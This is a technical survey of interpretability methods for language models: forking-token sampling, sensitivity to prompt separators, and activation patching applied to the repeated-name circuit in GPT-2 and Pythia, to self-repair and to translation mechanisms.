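With only 30 samples, a distribution can appear to change between two positions when it hasn't. If an answer's true probability is 0.50, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.09. The 2024 study also weighted each sample by the probability of its text, so a few likely texts could dominate an estimate.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with far more samples. On 100 MMLU questions, they took 200 samples for each likely alternative, at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model of the same size. For two questions, they took 1,000 samples.

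With more samples, most of the apparent changes disappeared. The final-answer distribution stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, but sharp changes remained at a few points. To check that the other changes were noise, the researchers divided the 1,000 samples into separate groups and measured how much the groups differed. Sampling noise should shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, which gives a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot, and they measured a slope of −0.49.

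The 2026 results therefore support the claim that forking tokens exist, but suggest that many smaller differences in a 30-sample analysis aren't real. The change points from 2024 are probably more reliable than a visual reading of the curves, because the statistical model is designed to detect abrupt changes that persist. The 2026 study used different models and only multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't directly retest the earlier figures.

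The original method needed about a million tokens per answer. Bigelow and colleagues (2026) reduced the sampling needed by pooling samples from neighbouring positions, except across an apparent fork. With 30 samples at every fourth token, this was as accurate as having 3.3 times as many samples. However, pooling didn't help near the larger forks, and it was slightly less accurate than the raw data near the largest ones. Testing only every 16th token missed many forks. A researcher could use the smoothed curve to find candidate forks, then take many samples at each token around them.

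Looking for positions where the model is uncertain about its next token takes less compute, but uncertainty doesn't imply that the choice matters. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model choosing between "company" and "company's", which uncertainty-based methods can mark as a fork even though both choices mean much the same. The paper therefore substitutes the alternatives and samples continuations to see whether the outcome changes.

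*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) examined where forks occur in solutions to problems from AIME24, a difficult mathematics competition. It reports that 83 percent of the forks came right after or in the middle of a key reasoning step, often at a variable, number or operator. The method chooses where to branch using estimates of the model's confidence, so this figure describes the branching points it chose and doesn't show that each of those tokens would change the final answer.

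*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows how a common word or punctuation mark can lead a model to leave something out. In three GSM8K problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started to go wrong at a frequent token. In one, it wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of the count. When the researchers weakened an internal signal that favours frequent tokens, the model wrote "invited" instead of the comma and reached the right answer.

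The researchers call the three cases illustrations, not a causal analysis of the tokens. Their change to the model could also have affected the words after "invited". A direct test would put "invited" into the unmodified model's text and let the model continue from there.

### Short answers

A model that answers with only a letter or "yes" has few points at which its output can diverge, but small edits to the prompt can still have large effects. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the character that separates worked examples in a prompt in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*. They tried 30 separators, including a new line, a comma and a question mark, and kept the examples and questions the same.

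| Model | Best MMLU accuracy | Worst MMLU accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (new line) | 33.7% ("&") | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% ("!") | 41.5% ("#") | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% ("!") | 30.8% ("?") | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% ("@") | 33.0% ("?") | 45.6 |

The separator occurs between every pair of examples, so changing it can alter several positions at once, unlike a single-token edit in a leave-one-out sweep. The table also shows the difference between the best and worst of 30 separators, which means one bad separator can produce a large gap. GPT-4o averaged 69.3 percent with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so most separators gave much more similar results than the 45.6-point gap suggests.

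Some of the harm may come from the model not knowing where one example ends and the next begins. When Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt naming the separator, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy rose from 49.7 to 63.9 percent. The separator's effect therefore depends on the rest of the prompt.

They also tested a task where the model looks up a word in a list of examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, using a new line instead of a space as the separator raised the relevant word's score by 25 percent. They call these scores attention scores and conclude that a good separator directs the model's attention to the relevant word. But they calculated them with feature ablation, which normally measures how the output changes when parts of the input are removed. That would show that the output depended more on the relevant word, but not which attention heads caused this.

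Deleting parts of a prompt can also show that a model doesn't need information that seems essential. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) edited yes-or-no questions from CLADDER, a program that generates problems about cause and effect. Each problem describes background conditions and a causal structure (which things affect which others), usually followed by probabilities. Removing the background, the causal structure or both lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, even though the problem lacked information needed for a formal solution. When the researchers removed probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

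Deleting a single token could lower accuracy far more. This result comes from one model, gpt-5.2, on questions about the overall probability of an event, which CLADDER calls "marginal" queries. Clarke and colleagues ran each original and edited question 100 times. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" lowered accuracy from 100 percent to about zero. In a nearly identical question, the model was right 8 percent of the time, and deleting any of several tokens raised this to nearly 100 percent.

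They think the models have learned superficial patterns from earlier CLADDER questions. Such patterns do exist, since a simple classifier reached 87 percent accuracy using features such as a question's length, certain phrases and a few of its probabilities. The deletions fit this explanation but don't show which pattern gpt-5.2 uses. Deleting "hard" also leaves the fragment "-working", so replacing "hard" with a word such as "slow" would help show whether the missing word or the damaged text caused the collapse.

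The two deletion results also measure different things. The drop of 0.6 to 4.2 points is an average over 9,866 questions. Answers that become right can offset answers that become wrong, so the models may have changed many more answers than the average suggests. The single-token result is how often gpt-5.2 answered one question correctly, and a large effect there might barely change its average. Step-by-step reasoning might also make the model less sensitive to deletions. On all marginal questions, gpt-5.2 scored 74.9 percent without reasoning and 99.1 percent with a moderate amount. Clarke and colleagues probably ran the single-token deletions without reasoning, since with it the model would very rarely score as low as 8 percent on a question.

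## Following a token's influence inside the model: repeated names

The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", because John is the one giving. If you replace the second "John" with "Alice", Mary and John each appear once, and either could get the drink. This substitution tests whether the second "John" affects the model's prediction. Researchers trace how its influence reaches the last position, where the model predicts the next word, by changing vectors inside the model. This prompt has become a standard example of that method.

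### A circuit for choosing the name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the task in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, then subtracted the logit of the repeated name from the logit of the name that appears once, which is the correct answer. The difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of prompts.

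They traced most of this behaviour to a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components that carries out a task. It contains 26 heads, and its main route has three stages:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has already occurred.
2. At the last position, S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pass the signal on.
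3. Also at the last position, name mover heads copy a name to the output. The signal reduces their attention to "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

Most of the signal seems to be about the position of the first "John" rather than the name. When Wang and colleagues changed only the position information from the early heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88 percent as much as when they changed the S-inhibition heads' output. Changing only the name had less than 8 percent of that effect.

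Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict an input edit that should cause errors. If the model relies on repetition to rule out John, repeating Mary's name too should weaken the preference for her. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model favoured John in 23.4 percent of prompts, up from 0.7 percent. Adding a sentence about John had no such effect, so the extra text alone wasn't the cause.

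When the researchers kept only the circuit and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, 87 percent of the logit difference remained. The account is still incomplete, because removing some groups of heads affected the circuit and the whole model very differently. GPT-2 Small is now old and tiny, but researchers still use it with this task, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

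### Activation patching, step by step

For the second "John", activation patching works like this:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
2. Run it on the prompt with "Alice" in place of the second "John", and save the internal vectors. This run is the donor.
3. Run the original prompt again. When the computation reaches the place under study, overwrite the vector there with the saved one, then let the rest of the run continue normally.
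4. Subtract the original logit difference from the new one.

The choice of donor prompt matters, just as the choice of substitute does for input edits. Zhang and Nanda recommend making the donor prompt by swapping in a similar token, because they found tentative evidence that some other methods make the model behave abnormally.

The direction of the patch matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that putting edited vectors into the original run shows which components are necessary for the behaviour, while putting original vectors into the edited run shows which are enough to restore it. Suppose two heads each carry the signal that "John" is repeated, and either one is enough. Replacing one head at a time in the original run changes nothing, so this test misses both. Restoring either one in the edited run brings back the preference for "Mary".

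A patch measures only part of what an input edit does. Let $x$ be the original prompt, $x'$ the edited prompt, $D$ the logit difference and $h$ the output of one component, such as a head. The total effect of the edit is

$$D(x') - D(x)$$

and the part that passes through the component is

$$D\big(x \mid h \leftarrow h(x')\big) - D(x)$$

where the arrow means that the component's output comes from the edited run. (These are changes after an edit, so a negative number here means a fall, whereas a positive token effect means a fall.) If the substitution lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 0, its total effect is −3.5. If replacing one head's output lowers it from 3.5 to 2.5, then −1 passes through that head. The parts for all the heads needn't add up to −3.5, because heads can duplicate each other or work only together, just as tokens can.

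Replacing a component's output can change the logits directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later components that respond to the change. The direct effect is the change in the logits when every later component keeps its original output. Wang and colleagues separated these routes with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen connections. They began with the heads that had large direct effects on the logits, which included the name movers. They then looked for heads that influenced the name movers, and continued back towards the input.

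### The same edit early and late in training

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used input edits and patches to study how this ability develops. They worked mainly with the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout training. Early in training, these models temporarily favour the repeated name over the correct one. The 160-million-parameter model reaches its low point at step 2,000 of 143,000, when it favours the correct name in only 31.7 percent of prompts and the average logit difference is −0.753.

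Both names are still unlikely at that point, with an average probability of 2.4 percent for "John" and 1.2 percent for "Mary", and some other word is the most probable in nearly 99 percent of prompts. The researchers would have missed the wrong preference if they had looked only at the text the model writes, or only at its general performance, which kept improving on ordinary text.

In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, replacing the second "John" with a third name raised the logit difference by 0.456 at the low point and lowered it by 4.076 at the end of training. The repeated name therefore pushed the model towards "John" early on and towards "Mary" later. The early edit raised the logit difference from −0.504 to about −0.05, which is almost no preference, so it didn't make the model good at the task. That makes sense, because the edited sentence gives no reason to prefer either name.

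The same edit in the 160M model raised the logit difference by 0.833 at the low point, and the share of prompts favouring the correct name rose from 30.9 to 50.4 percent. Most of the change came from a 0.681 drop in the logit for "John", while the logit for "Mary" rose by 0.152. Using a different third name gave a similar result, and editing a nearby filler word had a much smaller effect.

These edits show that the model's output depends on the second "John". They don't show whether the effect comes from the repetition or just from the extra mention of that name, because the substitution removes both.

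### Replacing the state at one position

To find where the model carries the information, Dahiya and Blondin left the prompt unchanged and replaced the residual stream at the second "John". In the 160M model, they replaced it in the fourth to sixth of the 12 layers, using vectors from a matched prompt with another name in that position. The change was +0.953 at the low point and −4.123 at the end of training. The state at this position therefore carries information that worsens the model's performance early in training and improves it later.

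They then repeated the test with random vectors of the same length as the originals, and also used random vectors at three other positions. The table gives the change in the logit difference.

| Position and replacement | Low point | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John", matched prompt | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Second "John", random vector | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First "John", random vector | +2.152 | +2.079 |
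| "Mary", random vector | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Token after the first "John", random vector | −0.815 | −4.450 |

Disrupting the first "John" helps the correct answer at both stages, and disrupting "Mary" hurts it at both. Only the effect of disrupting the second "John" changes sign between stages, so the reversal isn't just a general change in how the model responds to disruption.

The token after the first "John", meant as a neutral control, may not be neutral. In GPT-2 Small's circuit, some heads copy information about "John" to that token, and other heads use this information to detect the repetition. If the mature Pythia model has a similar route, the effect of −4.450 would reflect the loss of useful information rather than general damage. The result still supports the claim about the change of sign, but it doesn't measure how much harm disrupting an irrelevant position would do.

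Replacing the original vector with one from the matched prompt, which carries another name such as "Alice", has almost the same effect as replacing it with a random vector, which carries no name. If the imported "Alice" had caused the change, the two results should have differed, so the change must come from losing the original state. That state could contain the name "John", the fact that the name is repeated, or something else that affects the choice. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because replacing the whole vector removes everything at once. The logit difference also compares only "Mary" and "John", so it wouldn't show whether the imported state made "Alice" more likely.

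The influence can be located more precisely by position in the sentence than by layer. In a copy of the 160M model that they trained separately, the researchers replaced the state in four successive groups of three layers. The logit difference rose by 0.447, 0.388, 0.443 and 0.133, so no single group accounted for the early effect.

### What particular heads pass on

Attention heads can carry information from the two mentions of "John" to the last position. Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads that made the early model's answer worse. They replaced each head's output in turn and listed the heads whose replacement made the model favor the correct name more. Then, without changing the list, they measured the effect of those heads on new names and sentence templates.

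For this measurement they replaced each head's output at the last position with its average output over prompts where no name repeats. Averaging over many names avoids a problem with using a vector from a single donor prompt, which could have brought in a competing name that might by itself have improved the answer.

The logit difference has another weakness here. It can rise because "John" becomes less likely, even if an unrelated name overtakes "Mary". The researchers therefore added a three-name margin. With "Anna" as a name that isn't in the prompt, it is

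$$\ell(\text{Mary}) - \max\{\ell(\text{John}),\, \ell(\text{Anna})\}$$

This rises only if "Mary" gains on the stronger of the two rivals.

The better scores after averaging show that the heads' outputs harm the answer, but not what those outputs contain. A head's attention weights mix its value vectors together. To test what the outputs contain, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only these heads' value vectors at the first "John" with vectors from a prompt that had another name there. They left the second "John" in place. If the heads simply favoured whichever name was repeated, they should still have supported "John".

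The last two columns of the table show that their support moved to the new name.

| Model at its low point | Heads replaced | Averaging: change in logit difference | Averaging: change in three-name margin | Name swap: logit of repeated name | Name swap: logit of new name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 21 of 144 | +0.804 | +0.501 | −2.025 | +2.257 |
| Pythia 410M | 17 of 384 | +0.285 | +0.226 | −0.732 | +0.754 |
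| Pythia 1B | 22 of 128 | +0.381 | +0.139 | −0.364 | +0.417 |
| Separately trained 160M | 12 of 144 | +0.180 | +0.115 | −0.478 | +0.550 |

The name swap is the best evidence that these heads copy a name, because it changes the heads' input and the output changes to match. It applies to the heads as a group, and individual heads may have different functions. The averaging results are weaker for the three-name margin, because the 95 percent intervals for the 1B model and the separately trained model included zero when the researchers allowed for differences between the few sentence templates.

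They also compared the chosen heads with 200 sets of similar heads from the same layers. In the official 160M model, replacing the chosen heads raised the logit difference on this test's prompts by 1.092, while replacing a comparison set raised it by at most 0.056. In the separately trained model, replacing the chosen heads raised it by 0.319, barely more than the 0.316 from the best comparison set.

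Another explanation was that the model detects that the two mentions match and gives the name an extra boost. In that case, two mentions of "John" should raise its logit by more than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction was negative in all four models (−1.052 in the official 160M model), so two mentions raised the logit by less than that sum.

The researchers also found a direction in the residual stream that distinguished repeated names from names that appeared once. Removing it from the state at the second "John" lowered the early model's share of correct preferences from 31.7 to as little as 23.0 percent. Being able to read information from a vector doesn't show how that information affects the model's answers, so a researcher who had only found this direction might have blamed it for the wrong answers.

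### How the preference recovers

Dahiya and Blondin also looked for the head that contributes most to the correct preference at the end of training. In the 160M model, this head directs 93 percent of its attention from the last position to the second "John", and its output lowers the logit for that name. That share is less than 1 percent at the low point and 85 percent a thousand steps later, as the model recovers.

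They then copied the head's final parameters into the early model and changed nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, which is 35 percent of the total improvement from training. The same transplant gave 68 percent in the 410M model and 41 percent in the 1B model. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 left the logit difference at −0.535, so training must change what the head does as well as how strongly it does it. The early models therefore copy the repeated name before they have learned to suppress it.

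This head shows why direct and total effects need separate tests. When the researchers replaced the output of the first feed-forward block with its output for a prompt without repetition, the mature head's attention to the second "John" fell from 93 to 68 percent. When they changed only the direct connection from that block to the head, its attention didn't change. The block must affect the head through other components, which the researchers didn't identify.

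The full account covers only the three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, but parts of it hold more widely. Replacing the state at the second mention changed the logit difference by +0.434 and −3.955 in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, and by +0.045 and −5.137 in OLMo-1B, a model from another family. The reversal also appeared in 34 hand-written prompts with more varied wording. However, a similar test on subject-verb agreement showed a small positive effect throughout training and no reversal.

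Dahiya and Blondin note that they used relatively small models and structured tasks, so nobody knows how often the pattern occurs in larger models or ordinary writing. They also can't say why copying develops before suppression.

### When other components compensate

A component can play a large role even if replacing it changes little. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads from GPT-2 Small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Other heads, which the researchers called backup name movers, had begun to copy the correct name. This compensation is known as self-repair.

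McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport someone plays. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output from other prompts, and compared the total effect on the top answer's logit with the layer's direct effect. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, although you might expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose information they could have used.

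A later attention layer provided some of the compensation by contributing more after the ablation, which the researchers named the Hydra effect. The rest came from late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit but lowered it less once support for that answer had weakened. At the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair comes from training with dropout, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

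Two invented cases show why a single ablation is hard to interpret. In the first, head A adds 4 to the logit difference, and head B adds 3 only if A is removed. Removing A therefore lowers the logit difference from 4 to 3. In the second, A adds 4 and B always subtracts three quarters of whatever A adds, so removing A lowers the logit difference from 1 to 0. Both ablations have an effect of −1 even though A contributes 4, and B is a true backup only in the first case.

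Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is usually like the second case. They weakened a component gradually instead of removing it. A backup that switches on should stay at its normal level for a while and then rise, whereas a constant opposing force should shrink in proportion. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false, and in each of them one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. As the researchers weakened those neurons' signal, the contributions of later units changed roughly along a straight line:

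$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the signal's strength, which is 1 in the normal model and 0 when there is no signal. The slope $\gamma$ is negative for a unit that works against the signal. Of the 81 units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 slopes were negative. On the repeated-name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven worked against the signal.

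The results make a sudden switch unlikely for these units, although another smooth curve might fit as well as a straight line. The main experiments used one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers picked units whose output favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity. Ahmad and colleagues discuss a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda, which concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single mechanism.

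Both kinds of response can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. As the removals went on, the backup heads contributed more and the heads that normally suppress copying had less effect. Cutting only the direct connections from the ten heads to the backup heads didn't produce the backup response, so the backup heads seem to respond to something that other components pass on.

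Self-repair affects patches more than input edits. When an experimenter replaces "John" with "Alice", the whole model processes the new prompt, and the total effect is how much the output changes. When a patch replaces one head's output, other heads may compensate, so the result can understate what the head normally does. The mature suppressing head in Pythia 160M may be an example. Replacing its output with an average lowered the logit difference by 2.66, but the model still favoured the correct name in 78 percent of prompts. A researcher can check for this compensation by measuring the head's direct effect, or by removing the head together with those that might replace it.

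## Following a token's influence inside the model: the choice of language in translation

The prompt *English: "cloud" - Français: "* should continue with "nuage". Replacing "Français" with "Italiano" should change only the language of the answer, giving "nuvola", while replacing "cloud" with "lemon" instead should change only its meaning, giving "citron". Both influences have to reach the last position, and activation patching can show whether they get there together or separately.

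A language name may have little effect if the prompt also contains worked examples. Earlier lines such as *English: "lake" - Français: "lac"* already show that the answer should be in French. In experiments on attention heads, Lasnier and colleagues labeled the examples only with "Q" and "A", so the models had to infer the language from the translations. A sweep that edits only the last "Français" could therefore miss its influence, because the examples supply the same information. To change the language cleanly, an experimenter has to edit the name in every line and retranslate the examples.

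### Swapping the word and the language separately

In *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used pairs of prompts that shared only their format. In one pair, the donor prompt was to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other was to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last position from the donor run into the other run, one layer at a time. They then summed the probabilities of the first tokens of every dictionary translation, so that "magasin" and "boutique" both counted as French for "shop".

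In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, moving the patch to progressively later layers changed the answer twice. The results are averages over 200 pairs of prompts.

| Layer of the patch at the last position | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The middle row is the most informative because neither prompt was a request to translate "lemon" into Italian. At those layers, the donor's vector at the last position already specifies Italian but doesn't yet contain "book". The later layers take the meaning from the French word in the other prompt and produce "limone".

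Dumas and colleagues considered two possible explanations, that the model represents the meaning of "book" independently of any language or that it has a separate translation route for each pair of languages. They first patched the last token of the word to be translated, replacing its vector at a chosen layer and all later ones. When the patch started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model wrote "book" in Chinese. When it started later, the model wrote "lemon" in Chinese, presumably because information about the original word had already reached the last position.

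Both explanations fit that result, so the researchers averaged the vectors for "book" from five donor prompts with different input and output languages. If each vector were specific to one language pair, the average should have been an incoherent mix. Instead, the probability of "book" in Chinese rose. Averaging over different prompts with the same language pair produced no such rise, so the improvement probably came from mixing languages, which supports a representation of meaning shared across languages. The researchers saw the same behaviour in Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-70B, but only for single words in simple prompts.

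*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), the later version of this work, also checks the layers by putting the donor's last-position vector into a prompt whose examples each repeat an item. This format makes the model more likely to write out whatever the vector contains. The results agreed with the first experiment, where the donor's word became available at around layer 16.

### When "love" stays in English

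In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried removing the language signal rather than replacing it with another one through patching. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite each internal vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. In Gemma 2 2B, they grouped features from neighbouring layers when the features' strengths rose and fell together across the prompt, then picked out the groups associated with a particular word or target language.

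The table shows the model's most probable next tokens when it had to translate "love" into Spanish.

| Features set to zero | Most probable next tokens |
|---|---|
| None | "Amor" (41%), "amor" (19%) |
| Spanish | "Love" (42%), "love" (14%) |
| "love" | a quotation mark (5.9%), "El" (4.9%), "La" (4.4%) |

Without the language features, the model repeated the English word. Without the word features, it produced Spanish articles and punctuation, so it lost the word but mostly kept the language. With "red", removing the language features also changed the output from "rojo" to "Red". Because the input was already in English, the experiment can't show whether the model defaulted to English or copied its input.

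The researchers could also switch the language of the answer. For a question about the French word for "love", they removed the French features and strengthened the Spanish ones, and "amor" became the most probable answer at 41 percent. When they strengthened the German features instead, "Liebe" reached 68 percent. Across 11 words and three languages, such switches worked 98 percent of the time on average.

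That rate may be too high for other words, because the researchers chose the feature groups by hand and tested them on the same 11 words, although they changed the wording of the question. The effects probably don't come from general damage to the model, since removing the translation features left accuracy at 100 percent on questions about countries and verbs, and at 83 percent on translation questions about other words or languages.

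Deng and colleagues found word features from the first layer onwards, while language features were concentrated in later layers. The order seems reversed in Llama-2-7B because the two findings describe different things. A source word's own position contains information about that word from the start, but the patches in Llama-2-7B show when that information reaches the last position, which happens after the language information arrives.

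### Four donors for one position

A patch may improve a translation because the donor contains the meaning of that sentence, or because all the donor prompts share something, such as a request for English. Qian and Scherrer (2026) used several donors to distinguish these two explanations in *Language Defaults Before Content*.

The researchers chose sentences that Gemma-3-4B translated well in one direction and badly in another. For example, the model might translate a Chinese sentence well into English but badly into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. Each prompt contained five worked examples and ended with the name of the target language and a colon. They patched the vector at the last position, in one layer at a time, and only while the model was choosing its first output token. The model then wrote the rest of the translation normally.

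Let $h_i$ be the vector for sentence $i$ in the badly translated direction and $g_i$ the vector for the same sentence in the well-translated direction. Bars denote averages over all sentences. A control that works as well as the matched donor rules out the explanation in the last column.

| Donor | New vector | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | $g_i$ | (the case to explain) |
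| Shuffled | $g_j$, from another sentence | The effect needs the meaning of sentence $i$ |
| Mean | $\gamma\,\bar g$ | The effect needs the details of any one donor sentence |
| Mean difference | $h_i + (\bar g - \bar h)$ | The effect needs the original vector to be erased |

The factor $\gamma$ restores the vector's usual length. Averaging vectors that point in different directions shortens the result, so without this correction the mean donor could fail just because it was too short.

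### English first

Qian and Scherrer first looked at six combinations in which the donor prompts asked for English and the other prompts asked for another language. They compared the patched output with the correct English translation using chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words and word pairs. The table gives the gain in points over the unpatched output, averaged over 980 sentences.

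| Donor | Patch at layer 15 | Patch at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

All four donors switched the output to English at almost the same depth. In the six combinations, 68 to 94 percent of the outputs were in English. A donor from the wrong sentence worked as well as one from the right sentence, so the switch can't have depended on the sentence's meaning being in the layer 16 vector. Yet the output moved closer to the correct translation of the original sentence. As with "limone", the model must have taken the meaning from the source text in the unpatched part of its own run.

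Qian and Scherrer call this a default English signal. The patches alone don't justify "default", because these donor prompts explicitly specified English output. If every prompt produced the same English signal at layer 16, the mean difference would contain no language information, and adding it should not have switched the output. So the vectors must already differ at that layer depending on whether the prompt specifies English output.

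The logit lens gives better evidence for a default. It converts an intermediate vector into next-token probabilities as if the vector came from the last layer. In prompts asking for Nynorsk, common English function words had a total probability of 1.2 percent at layer 16, 47 percent at layer 22 and 3 percent at layer 33. The model therefore seems to move towards English before it shifts to Norwegian. These runs were unpatched, so they can't show whether the English stage is necessary.

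### Then the meaning, and finally the other languages

To test for meaning, the researchers used pairs of prompts with the same target language, so that the patch couldn't improve the output by changing its language. At layer 17, the matched donor raised the score by 1.79 chrF++ points, while the shuffled donor, a vector from the wrong sentence, lowered it by 2.35. The gap between them grew from 0.43 points at layer 16 to 4.43 at layer 17, as you would expect if the shuffled donor had begun to bring in the wrong meaning.

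They found a sharper change in a four-choice reading test. They used questions that the model got right in one language and wrong in another, and patched the successful run into the failing one. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 22 percent at layer 16 to 71 percent at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it levelled off at 26 and 24 percent.

The shuffled donor is an important control because the researchers chose questions that the model had answered wrongly in the weaker language. Without a patch, its accuracy on them was only 10 percent, so any disturbance that made it guess would raise accuracy towards 25 percent. Without the controls, a reader might take the rise from 10 to 22 percent at layer 16 as evidence of transferred meaning. Guessing can't explain the jump to 71 percent, but the donor may have supplied only the letter of the right answer, not an understanding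 of the passage.

For most other target languages, the switch came at layers 22 to 24 and was much less reliable. At the best layer, the patch changed the output from Khmer to Chinese in 44 percent of cases, from Nynorsk to Swedish in 12 percent and from Ukrainian to Russian in 8 percent. The estimate of layer 24 for closely related languages is therefore based on only a few sentences, though the logit lens gives it some support. In prompts asking for Russian, Cyrillic tokens had a total probability of 5 to 10 percent up to layer 23, 38 percent at layer 24 and 97 percent at layer 33.

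The apparent conflict between this late stage and the results for Llama-2-7B, where Italian replaced Chinese from layer 12 of 32, may come from the choice of target languages. Qian and Scherrer's early group includes widely used languages in the Latin alphabet, not just English, so it would include Italian. Both studies may therefore show that the output language can be determined early for some languages and only near the end for others. Dumas and colleagues used a different model and single words, so a direct test would have to vary only the target language.

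Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments on two other models:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Meaning transfers | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Closely related target languages separate | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Matched minus shuffled at the English switch, in chrF++ points | −0.02 | +0.95 | +0.74 |
| Matched minus shuffled when meaning transfers | +4.43 | +3.63 | +2.06 |
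| Reading accuracy at the last layer, matched / shuffled | 87% / 27% | 99% / 25% | 98% / 23% |

The order is the same in all three models, although only one layer separates the first two stages. The separation is least clear in Llama, where the switch to English happens gradually over layers 10 to 13. The matched donor already had a small but statistically significant advantage there, equal to 1.6 percent of the total effect.

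### A null result for the source sentence

Qian and Scherrer report in a footnote that they also patched the positions of the source sentence, using pairs with the same source but different target languages, such as English to Nynorsk and English to Swedish. This didn't change the log-probability of the reference translation, so they used only the last position in their other experiments.

Both prompts contained the same source sentence, so the patch replaced each word's vector with another vector for the same word. The vectors could differ only because of the text before them, chiefly the worked examples in another language. In a decoder-only model, they couldn't reflect the target language, which the prompt named after the sentence. The null result therefore suggests that any language information those vectors carried from the examples had little effect on the reference translation, not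 that the source tokens don't matter.

Testing the meaning of the source words requires a donor that contains different words. Dumas and colleagues used such a donor, replacing "lemon" with "book", and the translation changed completely. The two results are consistent if the source positions supply the meaning and the model takes the target language from elsewhere in the prompt.

The null result also doesn't rule out a language signal spread over several places. Qian and Scherrer note in their limitations that a patch may fail because the signal is at other positions or because the patch would have to change several layers together.

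### Heads that read the language name

Patching a whole residual-stream vector can show when information reaches a position, but not which attention heads brought it there. To look for those heads, *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) edited prompts such as *English: "cloud" - 中文: "*, replacing the language name 中文 ("Chinese") with "Nothing". It then used path patching to measure how each head's output from the edited prompt changed the logit of the correct translation.

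In Llama-2-7B, fewer than 5 percent of the attention heads changed that logit by more than 1 percent. Most of them were in layers 12 to 20 or in the last two layers. The important heads overlapped by more than 60 percent between translation directions that shared a source or target language, and by more than 70 percent between a direction and its reverse.

The researchers divided these heads into three kinds by which tokens they attend to from the last position. Source heads attend mainly to the word being translated, indicator heads to language names and punctuation such as colons, and positional heads to nearby tokens. Indicator heads could therefore carry the influence of "中文" to the last position. The evidence for this is still only an observation of attention, though it accounts for the size of the value vectors. A stronger test would change only the information those heads take from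 the language name, as Dahiya and Blondin did for a repeated name.

Replacing the selected heads' outputs with averages from the "Nothing" prompts sharply lowered the accuracy of English–Chinese word translation, while replacing random heads' outputs changed it by no more than 2 percentage points. The selected heads matter for the task, but the "Nothing" prompts lack both the target language and the clue that the model should translate. Replacing "中文" with "Français" would have isolated the choice of language better.

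Lasnier and colleagues found language heads using altered prompts with example translations in other languages, and what they call translation heads using altered prompts with unrelated sentences in the right language. On these prompts, they replaced each head's output with its average output from intact prompts and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token rose.

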